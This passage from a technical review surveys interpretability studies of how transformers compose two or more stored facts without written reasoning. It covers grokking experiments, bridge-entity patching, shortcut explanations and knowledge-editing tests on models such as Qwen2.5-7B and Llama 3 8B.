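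Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, set up the design that most later studies reuse. Their invented world has 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations that lead to randomly chosen entities, which makes 40,000 facts. A two-hop question consists of a subject and two relations, in the style of "Lyon, country, capital". The model, an eight-layer transformer of the GPT-2 type, sees two kinds of fact in training:

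- **Combined facts** (38,000) appear singly and also as parts of two-hop questions.
- **Isolated facts** (2,000) appear only singly.

In one version, training included 273,600 two-hop questions, a little over a third of those that the combined facts allow. The model fitted them after about 14,000 steps, but by then it had never answered more than 9.2% of the withheld pairings of combined facts correctly. Training for about 50 times as long brought accuracy on these pairings close to 100%. Researchers use the term grokking for such a jump long after a model has fitted its training data. On pairs of isolated facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

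Wang and colleagues explain the jump by counting what the model has to store. To memorise everything, it must store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. If it composes the answers instead, it needs at most 80,000 facts, with one copy of each in the lower layers for the first hop and another in the upper layers for the second. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, gradually favours the solution that stores less. Two results support this explanation: the jump came earlier with stronger weight decay and with a higher ratio of two-hop questions to single facts. With 18 two-hop questions per combined fact, the model reached 96.7% on withheld pairings before it had finished fitting its training data.

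### Readable first, used later

After grokking, the hidden state at the position of the first relation contains the bridge entity after layer 5, and the remaining layers combine it with the second relation. Wang and colleagues replaced this state with one from a run with a different first relation and counted how often the top answer changed. The effect was very weak at the start of grokking and grew greatly as accuracy on withheld pairings rose. The logit lens showed the bridge entity at this position throughout, so it was readable long before the model's answer depended on it.

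That count includes any change of answer, even one caused by disruption. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test, which requires the specific answer that the new bridge predicts. In the Lyon example, this would mean copying the state at "country" from "Lyon, country, currency" into "Seville, country, capital", and counting a success only if the model answered "Paris", which is not the answer to either question. The second relation also comes after the copied position, so the copied state can't include the result of applying it. This avoids the main weakness of the Dallas and Qwen2.5-7B swaps, whose source prompts already asked for a capital.

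The table shows how often the logit lens recovered the bridge at three stages of training, for each kind of first-hop fact.

| Stage | Withheld questions the model can answer | Readable, combined facts | Readable, isolated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost none | 92.1% | 67.7% |
| 2 | Pairs of combined facts | 98.8% | 81.3% |
| 3 | Also an isolated fact followed by a combined one | 99.9% | 99.8% |

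In the first stage, swaps almost never worked, even though the bridge was readable more than nine times out of ten. Once the model could answer withheld questions, swaps began to work, mostly at the first relation in the middle layers.

Training on single facts explains the early readability, because it teaches the model to answer "France" after "Lyon, country". A transformer processes those words the same way whether or not "capital" follows, since earlier positions can't attend to later ones. France therefore has to become readable there even if the model has memorised all its two-hop answers.

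The bridge became more uniform as the model learned to combine facts. In the first stage, states for the same entity pointed in different directions depending on the question. Later they clustered, first for combined facts and then for isolated ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested whether this mattered by replacing the bridge with the same entity's state from another fact. If "Lyon, country" and "Nice, country" produce interchangeable versions of France, the answer should stay Paris. Early in training it usually didn't. The success rate then rose together with accuracy on withheld questions, first for replacements from combined facts and later for those from isolated facts. Replacing the state with noise lowered accuracy, so the unchanged answers don't mean that the model was ignoring this position.

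### Why a known fact can fail as the second hop

The model eventually learned to use isolated facts as first hops, but never as second hops. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* traces the failure to the layers where the model looks facts up. Blocking attention from the relation to the subject in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected recall of single facts, because the lower layers had already retrieved the answer. In two-hop questions, blocking attention from the second relation to the first in the same layers reduced accuracy almost to zero. The second lookup has to happen in the upper layers, since the bridge isn't ready before then, but those layers learn a fact only if training uses it as a second hop. An isolated fact such as "France, capital" is therefore stored only in the lower layers, and the model forms the correct bridge too late to look the fact up there.

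Two repairs support this account. In the first, the experimenters trained only layers 6 to 8 to answer the isolated facts from hidden states for entities and relations, without showing the model any new two-hop questions. Accuracy on isolated second hops rose substantially. In the second, they made the top four layers share parameters with the bottom four, so both used the same store of facts. The model then correctly answered 97% of questions with a combined fact followed by an isolated one, and 84% of those with two isolated facts.

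Sharing also changed the format of the bridge. The cosine similarity between the bridge state after layer 5 and the state that the entity's own name produces after layer 1 was about zero without sharing and 0.81 with it. The ordinary model therefore gives a clear example of a bridge in a form that the second hop can't use, at least for isolated facts. A probe would find the bridge, but a swap would fail because the model has no working route to the answer, not because it takes a shortcut.

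### Four hops, one layer after another

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to longer chains. They arranged 500 invented people in five tiers of 100 and linked each person to 20 people in the next tier through relations such as "teacher" and "instructor". They wrote the facts and questions in English and trained a model with the smallest GPT-2 architecture on all the facts and some of the questions.

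| Question | Training questions needed | Share of all possible questions | Accuracy on withheld questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Three-hop | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| Four-hop | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% |

The middle columns give the smallest number of training questions tested that brought accuracy above 80%. With half as many, the three-hop model scored 4.9% and the four-hop model 6.3%. Each added hop multiplied the number of questions needed by 10 and the number of possible questions by 20, so the share the model had to see halved. Starting with shorter questions and adding longer ones in stages reduced the four-hop requirement to 100,000.

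Yao and colleagues then examined the four-hop model. They could read all the bridges from the last token of the prompt with a linear probe, which did poorly at other positions. To find out when the model used each bridge, they copied the last token's state, one layer at a time, from a question that differed in a single entity along the chain. Suppose the original question leads through Robert, William and Alice to the answer, Frank. To test the second hop, they would choose a question that leads through Robert, Diana and Alice to Frank.

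Copying the state at a layer where the model is about to continue from William makes it continue from Diana instead, and Frank becomes less likely. Because both questions have the answer Frank, the copied state can't lower Frank's probability by bringing in a different answer. Once the model has reached Alice, the two states should agree on everything that matters, and copying should not make Frank less likely. The layers where copying lowers Frank's probability therefore show when the second bridge is in use.

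Changing the first bridge had its largest effect in the first layer and little effect after that. Changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and changing later entities mattered in later layers still. Step-by-step recall predicts this order, which is the reverse of the order in which entities became readable at the last token in Llama 3 8B. Yao and colleagues measured only how much probability the right answer lost. They could also have checked whether the model instead gave the answer that follows from Diana, since the invented facts determine that answer too.

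They also prove that, for some sets of relations, a transformer needs more layers as chains get longer, provided that its attention doesn't depend on the subject:

L ≥ k ÷ (8pdH)

Here L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the bits of precision, d the width of the hidden state and H the number of attention heads per layer. For a model with a hidden state of width 768 and 12 heads per layer at 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound allows four hops in a single layer. The evidence for a layer-by-layer lookup comes from the interventions.

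### A shortcut that was never in the training data

A model may answer a withheld combination correctly without using a bridge. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, found an apparent case of this in a model with shared parameters. They added training questions that used each isolated fact as a second hop, but never as a first hop. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but the correct bridge couldn't be read from the middle layers. When the added questions used isolated facts in both positions, the bridge was readable for every correct answer.

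He and colleagues used only the logit lens to look for the bridge, so the first model may have stored it in another form. But that model also failed to combine new facts with old ones after further training, which suggests it had learned something narrower.

A model with no room to represent the bridge entity can also pass the test. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained models only on single facts, with no two-hop questions. An ordinary GPT-2 model trained this way failed on two-hop questions. To use real places as an illustration, the researchers took its hidden state after "Lyon, country" and inserted it in place of "France" in "France, capital". The model never answered "Paris". Training had not required its representation of France as an answer to match its representation of France in a question.

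Their remedy, the identity bridge, adds a trivial task in which the model sees "France" and has to answer "France". Two-hop questions then began to work, even in a one-layer model so simple that it only adds up fixed scores for the words in the question:

logits = W[Lyon] + W[country] + W[capital]

Each row of W holds one word's contribution to every possible answer. The invented numbers below show how adding these contributions can answer a two-hop question.

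| | France | Spain | Paris | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Country | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Capital | −5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Sum** | **2** | **−2** | **3** | **2** |

"Country" and "capital" only favour one kind of answer over another. Paris scores higher than Madrid because of the 1 in Lyon's row, although training never paired Lyon with Paris. The identity task requires the row for "France" to favour France, and the second fact requires it to favour Paris as well. Lyon's row also has to favour France. Gradient descent tends towards matrices whose rows are built from a few common patterns (a low nuclear norm), so Lyon's row also raises the score of Paris, which produces the 1. Lin and colleagues prove that, with one relation per hop and many entities, the right answer scores highest on every two-hop question if training includes the identity task, and does not if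 training leaves it out.

They call this solution a shortcut pattern, and it does lead directly from subject to answer. No hidden state holds France while the model answers the question, so an experimenter would have nothing to swap. But the model did combine two facts during training, when the link from France to Paris shaped the row for Lyon. When it answers, it only looks up the result.

The co-occurrence check used in SOCRATES can't exclude this kind of shortcut. A correct answer on such a dataset is good evidence that the model combined two facts, but it may have combined them before it was asked the question. Only an intervention while the model is answering can distinguish this from combining them at that time.

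With this shortcut, however, accuracy was nearly perfect when there was one first-hop relation and fell steadily as the number rose to nine. This makes sense for a sum of fixed scores, because when Lyon's row has to support the capital of its country, the birthplace of its mayor and several other places, the relation words do little to pick out the right one. Standard GPT-2 and small models built like Llama, Qwen and Gemma declined in much the same way as the one-layer model. With stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights, GPT-2's accuracy fell less, and its state after "Lyon, country" moved closer to its state for "France". Real cities have far more than nine relations, so shortcuts of this kind probably can't account for most of a large model's answers.

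Lin and colleagues also looked for such links in pretrained models after fine-tuning them on single facts. When a model had newly learned to answer a two-hop question, a prompt that skipped the first relation, such as one asking which city a novel "was born" in, made the right city more likely. They interpret this as a direct link from the novel to the city, but a model that fills in the missing author by itself would show the same change.

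### Swapping the bridge between latent steps

Some models get extra computation between the question and the answer without writing any words. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI, a training method that replaces written reasoning with a fixed number of vectors, or latent steps. Their main model has three layers and takes six latent steps between a start marker and an end marker. Its task is arithmetic with remainders after division by 50:

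s₂ = x₁ · x₂ + 1, s₃ = s₂ · x₃ + 1

The bridge is s₂ and the answer is s₃. For the inputs 6, 7 and 3, the bridge is 43 and the answer is 30. For 4, 5 and 3, the bridge is 21 and the answer is 14. Liang and Pan paired questions like these, which have the same last number but different bridges, and copied the state at one position from the second question (the donor) into the first. If the model uses the bridge at that position, its answer should change from 30 to 14.

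The table compares this with another experiment, in which the answer position could attend to only one of the latent steps and to neither of the two markers.

| Position | Answer flips to the donor's after a swap | Accuracy with only this position visible |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Step 6 | 0% | 28% |

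A linear probe could read the bridge almost perfectly at all six steps. With only step 5 visible, the model answered 47% of questions correctly, far above the 2% expected from guessing, so that step carries usable information. The swaps at steps 5 and 6 gave no sign that the model uses the copies there, but the step 5 swap fails because the earlier steps still hold the original bridge. Swapping several steps at once would show how much the later ones contribute.

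The start marker shows the opposite pattern. It contributes almost nothing directly to the answer position, but later steps depend on it, so a swap at the marker changes those steps too.

The copied state probably didn't carry the donor's answer, because the latent steps don't seem to hold the last number, x₃. When Liang and Pan corrupted x₃, restoring the original states at the latent steps recovered none of the lost accuracy, while restoring the state at the answer position recovered all of it. The model evidently combines the bridge with x₃ only at the end. The copied state might still hold x₁ and x₂ rather than their result. Swapping states between questions with different inputs but the same bridge would test this, as Shalev Merin did by replacing a city with another from the same country.

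The step-by-step pattern didn't extend to long chains. With four or more hops, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. Using 50 as the modulus makes this possible, because 29 of the 49 possible multipliers destroy information about earlier steps. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders. The last few inputs therefore often largely determine the answer. A prime modulus such as 41 avoids this loss of information. When the modulus was prime, accuracy dropped sharply and the intermediate values were no longer readable.

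### How much carries over to large models

None of these studies shows how often a pretrained model composes facts, and their training conditions are very different from pretraining. At the batch size Wang and colleagues used, the model reached near-perfect accuracy only after more than a thousand passes through the same data, whereas an obscure fact may appear only a few times in a large model's training data, in varied wording. Ye and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary guidance for large models, whose knowledge is much richer.

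Some of the differences seem to matter little. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models and with two-token names, though longer names delayed the jump. The shared-parameter repair also worked on text based on Wikidata, where a GPT-style model correctly answered 79% of questions with an isolated second hop.

The location of the bridge carries over less well to large models. Wang's model holds it at the first relation, because the subject comes first in the prompt. In Yao and colleagues' questions, the subject comes near the end, and the bridges appear at the last token. The questions given to Qwen2.5-7B have a similar word order, but that model uses the country at the city's token. Experimenters therefore can't use a small model to determine where to intervene in a large one.

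The most useful idea to test in large models is that a fact works as a second hop only if training has used it as one. This might help explain why models did so much better on SOCRATES when the bridge was a country than when it was a year. Ordinary text constantly relies on unstated countries, as when an article about Lyon mentions the president, but it rarely requires a reader to work out an unstated year and recall who hosted the Olympics that year. The idea is consistent with recent models' success at going from Tesla's age at death to radon, the element with that atomic number, since other texts may have used atomic numbers in a similar way. OLMo's training text is public, so one could test the idea directly by counting how often the text uses each fact with its subject unstated, then checking whether those facts work better as second hops than equally common facts whose subject is always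 named.

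## Changing a first-hop fact and checking whether the answer follows

A swap changes the bridge in the hidden states of a single run. An experimenter can instead change the fact that the model has stored and let the model form the new bridge itself, which leaves no layer, position or strength to choose. For example, Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, used the false statement that gelato comes from Portugal. The test goes as follows:

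1. Check that the model places gelato in Italy, and that it answers "Rome" when asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated.
2. Train the model on several wordings of the false statement, none of which mentions a capital.
3. Ask which country gelato comes from, to confirm that the model now answers "Portugal".
4. Repeat the two-hop question.

If the model composes the two facts, its answer should change to "Lisbon". If it uses a shortcut from gelato to Rome, its answer should remain "Rome", because the training does not change that association. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Rome".

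The model may have used a shortcut, or it may not have recalled Portugal while processing the two-hop question. It could answer "Portugal" to the direct question but still represent Italy in the two-hop question, and composed recall would then also give Rome. The invented numbers from the Lyon example can illustrate this ambiguity. The bridge route again adds 4 to the logit of the capital of whichever country is in the hidden state, and the shortcut from gelato adds 2 or 5 to the logit of Rome.

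| Bridge in the two-hop question after the edit | Shortcut adds 2 | Shortcut adds 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Rome 2, Lisbon 4 | Rome 5, Lisbon 4 |
| Still Italy | Rome 6, Lisbon 0 | Rome 9, Lisbon 0 |

The model answers Rome in three of the four cases, although the bridge route is active in all of them. Getting the old answer is good evidence of a shortcut only if the edit changed the bridge in the two-hop question itself. Even then, it shows only that the shortcut is stronger than the bridge route, which may still be active.

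### How often edited models kept the old answer

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, used this test to look for shortcuts in GPT-J 6B and LLaMA-2 7B. They took 3,000 questions with two to four hops from MQuAKE. In their main example, an edit changes the host of the next Olympic Games from Japan to France. The model's answer for the host continent should then change from Asia to Europe, but a shortcut from the Olympics to Asia would preserve the old answer.

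Before editing anything, they looked for two signs of shortcuts. The first was how often the subject and the final answer appeared in the same Wikipedia paragraph. More than two thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once. "Twitter" and "United States of America", the subject and answer of a question about the citizenship of Twitter's CEO, appeared together 35,435 times.

The second sign was which MLP neurons mattered for the answer. Ju and colleagues estimated each neuron's contribution to the probability P of the correct answer:

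Attr(w) = (w̄ ÷ m) × Σ ∂P(k·w̄ ÷ m) / ∂w, summed over k = 1 to m

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation. The calculation raises the neuron from zero to w̄ in m = 20 steps and adds up how strongly P responds at each step. A model that recalls the facts in turn should use many of the same neurons for the combined question as for the single facts. In GPT-J, the overlap was 3.4% for pairs that appeared together at most ten times and 2.9% for more frequent pairs. Shortcuts would lower the overlap for frequent pairs in this way, but both overlaps are so small that they are weak evidence about how the model answers. Many of the neurons may respond to the wording of a question, which also differs between the combined and single-fact versions.

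They then edited the models with three methods (MEND, ROME and MEMIT) and asked each combined question in three wordings. They attributed a failure to a shortcut if the model answered all the single-fact questions correctly after the edit but still gave the old answer to the combined question. The table shows how often this happened for at least one wording. The last two columns show the rates before and after an attempt to erase the shortcuts, and cover only pairs that appeared together more than ten times in Wikipedia.

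| Model and method | Old answer, all cases | Old answer, frequent pairs | New answer, frequent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 19.0% | 25.8% → 25.4% | 29.2% → 29.6% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 14.6% | 18.8% → 17.5% | 13.7% → 15.8% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 19.2% | 25.9% → 22.1% | 12.5% → 14.1% |
| LLaMA-2, MEND | 21.0% | 31.1% → 21.5% | 25.0% → 23.8% |
| LLaMA-2, ROME | 24.1% | 32.1% → 25.4% | 17.7% → 19.2% |
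| LLaMA-2, MEMIT | 21.6% | 29.3% → 22.1% | 17.5% → 20.1% |

Ju and colleagues attribute about 20% of failures to shortcuts, but the percentages are shares of all cases, including those where the edit failed on the single facts. When those cases are excluded, the models kept the old answer in 24% to 37% of the remaining cases. More often, in 39% to 58% of all cases, the models gave a wrong answer other than the old one for at least one wording, which a shortcut doesn't predict.

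The models kept the old answer most consistently for pairs that often appear together. This supports the shortcut explanation, but such pairs also tend to involve well-known facts, and a well-known first fact may be harder to overwrite in every context.

Ju and colleagues tried to erase the shortcuts by setting to zero the neurons that mattered for the combined question in all three wordings. The rate of old answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in LLaMA-2 and by less than 4 in GPT-J, but the rate of new answers rose by at most 3 points and in one case fell. If a shortcut had been the only thing blocking the new answer, new answers should have risen about as much as old ones fell.

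The procedure also can't distinguish a shortcut from composed recall. It selects neurons that support the old answer by either route, so it may remove part of the second hop. In their survey, Pan and colleagues describe these neurons as "shortcut neurons" that encode a direct link between the first and last entities, which is more than the experiment shows.

### Failures that a shortcut can't explain

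Models also fail to combine entirely new facts, for which a shortcut has no old answer to preserve. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* used 693 invented chains, such as one in which Russ's spouse is Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 chains, the training data included both the single facts and the two-hop question, to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, each in 30 wordings. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o learned the facts and could usually combine them in written reasoning, but did no better than chance on the 243 chains when they had to answer directly. For Llama and Qwen, the correct answer was hardly more probable than a randomly chosen one.

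One possible reason is that the bridge forms too late for the second lookup, as in small models trained from scratch. The researchers tested this by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second, but accuracy stayed close to chance. They also point out that if facts were stored in random layers, about half the chains would be in the right order, so order alone can't explain an almost complete failure.

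They hypothesize that the first lookup produces the bridge entity in a form that the second lookup may be unable to use. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce a state that makes "Hay" the next word. Training on where Hay was born teaches it to start from the state it forms after processing "Hay". Nothing in the training requires these two states to match. Written reasoning avoids the problem because the model outputs "Hay" and then takes it as input.

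The researchers present this as speculation, and one of their results fits it only partly. They taught Llama 3 8B invented first-hop facts involving real entities, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly, compared with about 65% when the question named the real entity. Here too, training taught the bridge entity only as an output, yet the model sometimes completed the second hop, possibly because some facts about the real entities had already appeared as second hops in pretraining. The small models in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also needed to be trained on facts as second hops.

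Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found that copying a hidden state to another layer could correct many wrong answers to two-hop questions. They trained six Qwen and Llama models on biomedical and academic facts that the models mostly didn't know. The two-hop questions chained these facts together, for example from an embryo to a protein found there, and from that protein to a drug that targets it. Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts but answered only 12.4% of the chained questions. Dai and colleagues then copied the hidden state at the subject from one layer into another layer of the same model on the same question. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to 50.4%.

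The copied state came from the model's own run on the question, so the patch added no outside information. The knowledge must have been present, but in a layer where the second hop couldn't use it. The 50.4% is an upper limit because the experimenters used the correct answers to choose the best layers. In all six models and both fields, patching at least doubled accuracy on chained questions.

### Replacing the bridge after an edit

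Shi tested whether the bridge was also the problem when the new fact replaced an old one. In each of the 213 test questions, which came from MQuAKE, the edit changed only the first fact. After fine-tuning on the new fact and six paraphrases, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B almost always recalled it, and they already knew 86% to 91% of the second facts. But they gave the new two-hop answer to only about 30% of the questions, whereas before editing they had answered 51% to 54% of the original versions correctly.

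To see what had happened to the bridge, Shi compared two hidden states in the same layer:

distance = ‖h − e‖² ÷ ‖e‖²

Here h is the edited model's state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "the country where gelato originated", and e is the unedited model's state after the new entity's name in a neutral sentence, "This is about Portugal". At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the median distance between h and e was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after it, so fine-tuning had not moved h closer to e. In 62% of questions, h was still closer to the old entity's state after the edit.

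Many of the old answers may therefore have come from composed recall with an old bridge. However, between 25% and 56% of the wrong answers after fine-tuning named the new bridge itself. For example, Qwen2.5-7B learned that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, and then answered "Latvia" when asked for the official language of her country of citizenship. Neither a shortcut nor a completed second hop would produce that answer.

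Shi then replaced h with e in a middle layer and ran the remaining layers. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with ranges that cover several ways of training the model on the new fact.

| State placed at the bridge | New two-hop answer |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 21–28% |
| New entity, as the model reads it | 54–55% |
| Old entity or an unrelated one | At most 20% |

The same replacement raised success to 35–45% in Llama 3 8B and 45–51% in Qwen3-8B. The second hop evidently still worked for many of the questions the edited models had failed. The controls rule out the possibility that any named entity in that position would help. The inserted state is unlikely to have contained the new answer, because it came from a sentence that contained no question about Portugal.

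Shi replaced the whole state, which may have removed information about gelato along with the old bridge. If a shortcut used that information, the replacement would have weakened the shortcut too. So the success rate doesn't show how often the new bridge could overcome an intact shortcut.

Shi made the same replacement in the unedited models, which makes the experiment an ordinary swap. The answer matched the inserted entity for 68% of questions in Qwen2.5-7B, 57% in Llama 3 8B and 58% in Qwen3-8B. The models scored only 43% to 51% on the original questions in the same format, so they answered more accurately with a clear representation of the bridge than with the one they formed from its description.

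A separate experiment shows that the models didn't always need that representation. Shi blocked later positions from attending to the bridge in two-hop questions that the unedited models answered correctly. Doing this from an early layer onwards removed only 40% to 48% of the correct answers. The rest may have come from a shortcut, or from information about the bridge that reached the end of the question by another path.

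### Which form the second hop can use

Shi also trained edits that changed the bridge directly. The training added penalties for the distance between h and e and for changing the bridge for other subjects. The models then gave the new answer to 71%, 62% and 63% of the 213 questions, more than they had answered correctly with their original facts. The scoring was generous, since it accepted the right name anywhere in a short output. Rejecting outputs that also named the bridge or the old answer lowered the rates to 50%, 45% and 53%, compared with 30% to 37% for the original facts.

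By changing only the target of this training, Shi could compare different forms of the same entity. The ranges cover the three models.

| Target for the bridge's hidden state | New two-hop answer |
|---|---|
| State after reading the name in a neutral sentence | 62–71% |
| State just before copying the name from the text | 49–67% |
| Output-layer vector for the name | 22–23% |
| Input embedding of the name | 25–27% |
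| State after reading an unrelated name | 15–23% |

The hypothesis in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* predicts that the output-layer vector will fail. That vector makes the model likely to output "Portugal" but gives the second hop little information it can use. However, the second row shows that when the model is about to copy a name it has just read, its state both prepares it to output the name and works as a bridge. So preparing an output isn't what makes a state unusable. The input embedding also fails, which suggests that the second hop needs the representation the model builds after reading the name, not the raw vector for the word.

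The same training helped when the invented first facts linked fictional people to real entities. Llama 3 8B answered 49% of those two-hop questions correctly, compared with 17% after ordinary fine-tuning and 67% when the question named the real entity. Because the people were fictional, the model had no previously learned association between their names and the answers to override.

### When the new answer appears for another reason

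An edited model can also pass the test without using the bridge if the fine-tuning text contains the answer. In Shi's set, 31 of the 213 answers appeared in that text. For example, a paraphrase might ask "which Asian country" someone belongs to when the two-hop question asks for the continent. Excluding those 31 questions lowers the success rate of ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B from 30% to 21%, so about two fifths of the fine-tuned model's correct answers were ones it had seen during the edit. The rate for edits that changed the bridge directly fell less, from 71% to 66%.

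Training may also create a new shortcut, even if the training text never mentions the answer. Lin and colleagues interpret their fine-tuning results this way. If learning that gelato comes from Portugal links gelato directly to Lisbon, the model can give the new answer without recalling Portugal when it answers. Measuring the bridge after the edit can't rule this out, but restoring the old bridge can test it. Shi restored the old entity in a middle layer of models trained to change the bridge there, and success fell from 51–53% to 12–31%, so most of the new answers depended on the new bridge.

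### Where the edit takes effect

The result also depends on which fact the experimenter changes and which layers the edit affects. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that models tend to retrieve a fact from deeper MLP layers when the question doesn't name the fact's subject than when it does. An edit made with a single-fact prompt mostly changes the shallow layers, so the model may still retrieve the old fact when a two-hop question needs the new one as its second hop.

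Shi's results with AlphaEdit, which changes early MLP layers, fit this account. The models gave the new answer 30% to 58% of the time when the edit changed only the first fact, whose subject the question names, but only 6% to 12% of the time when it changed only the second. MQuAKE contains both kinds of edit, so Ju and colleagues may have attributed some old answers to shortcuts when the edit had simply changed the second fact only in the early layers.

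In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) taught GPT-2 Large, an older 36-layer model, the same new facts by updating different sets of components. When they updated only the MLPs, the model answered 59% of direct questions and 26% of multi-hop questions correctly. When they updated the components that most influenced its multi-hop answers, it answered 73% and 68% correctly. A low multi-hop score after one kind of edit is therefore weak evidence of how often the model uses shortcuts.

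They also looked for attention heads that handle the bridge and others that handle the answer. They paired a question about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country with the same question about Lionel Messi's. During the run on Messi, they restored the output of one head from the run on Santos and measured how much of the difference it recovered:

IE = (m_restored − m_Messi) ÷ (m_Santos − m_Messi)

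To measure the effect on the answer, Zhao and colleagues defined m as the logit of Portugal's head of state minus the logit of Argentina's. To measure the effect on the bridge, they repeated the procedure on the first-hop question alone, with m as the logit of "Portugal" minus the logit of "Argentina". They averaged each effect over 100 cases.

Of the model's 720 heads, 54 recovered at least 1% of one of the differences. Fourteen affected the bridge more than twice as much as the answer, nine did the reverse, and the other 31 affected both. The median layer was 23 for the bridge heads and 31 for the answer heads (p = 0.016). Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a tendency, not a strict division of labour.

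The order fits composed recall, but the bridge measurement comes from a question whose answer is "Portugal". A head that helps the model output that word does not necessarily supply Portugal to a second hop. The 31 shared heads might only carry information about Santos to the end of the question, which a shortcut would also require. A direct test would copy the outputs of the 14 bridge heads from the first-hop question about Messi into the two-hop question about Santos. If these heads supply the bridge, Argentina's head of state should become a more likely answer, even though the question about Messi doesn't ask for a head of state.
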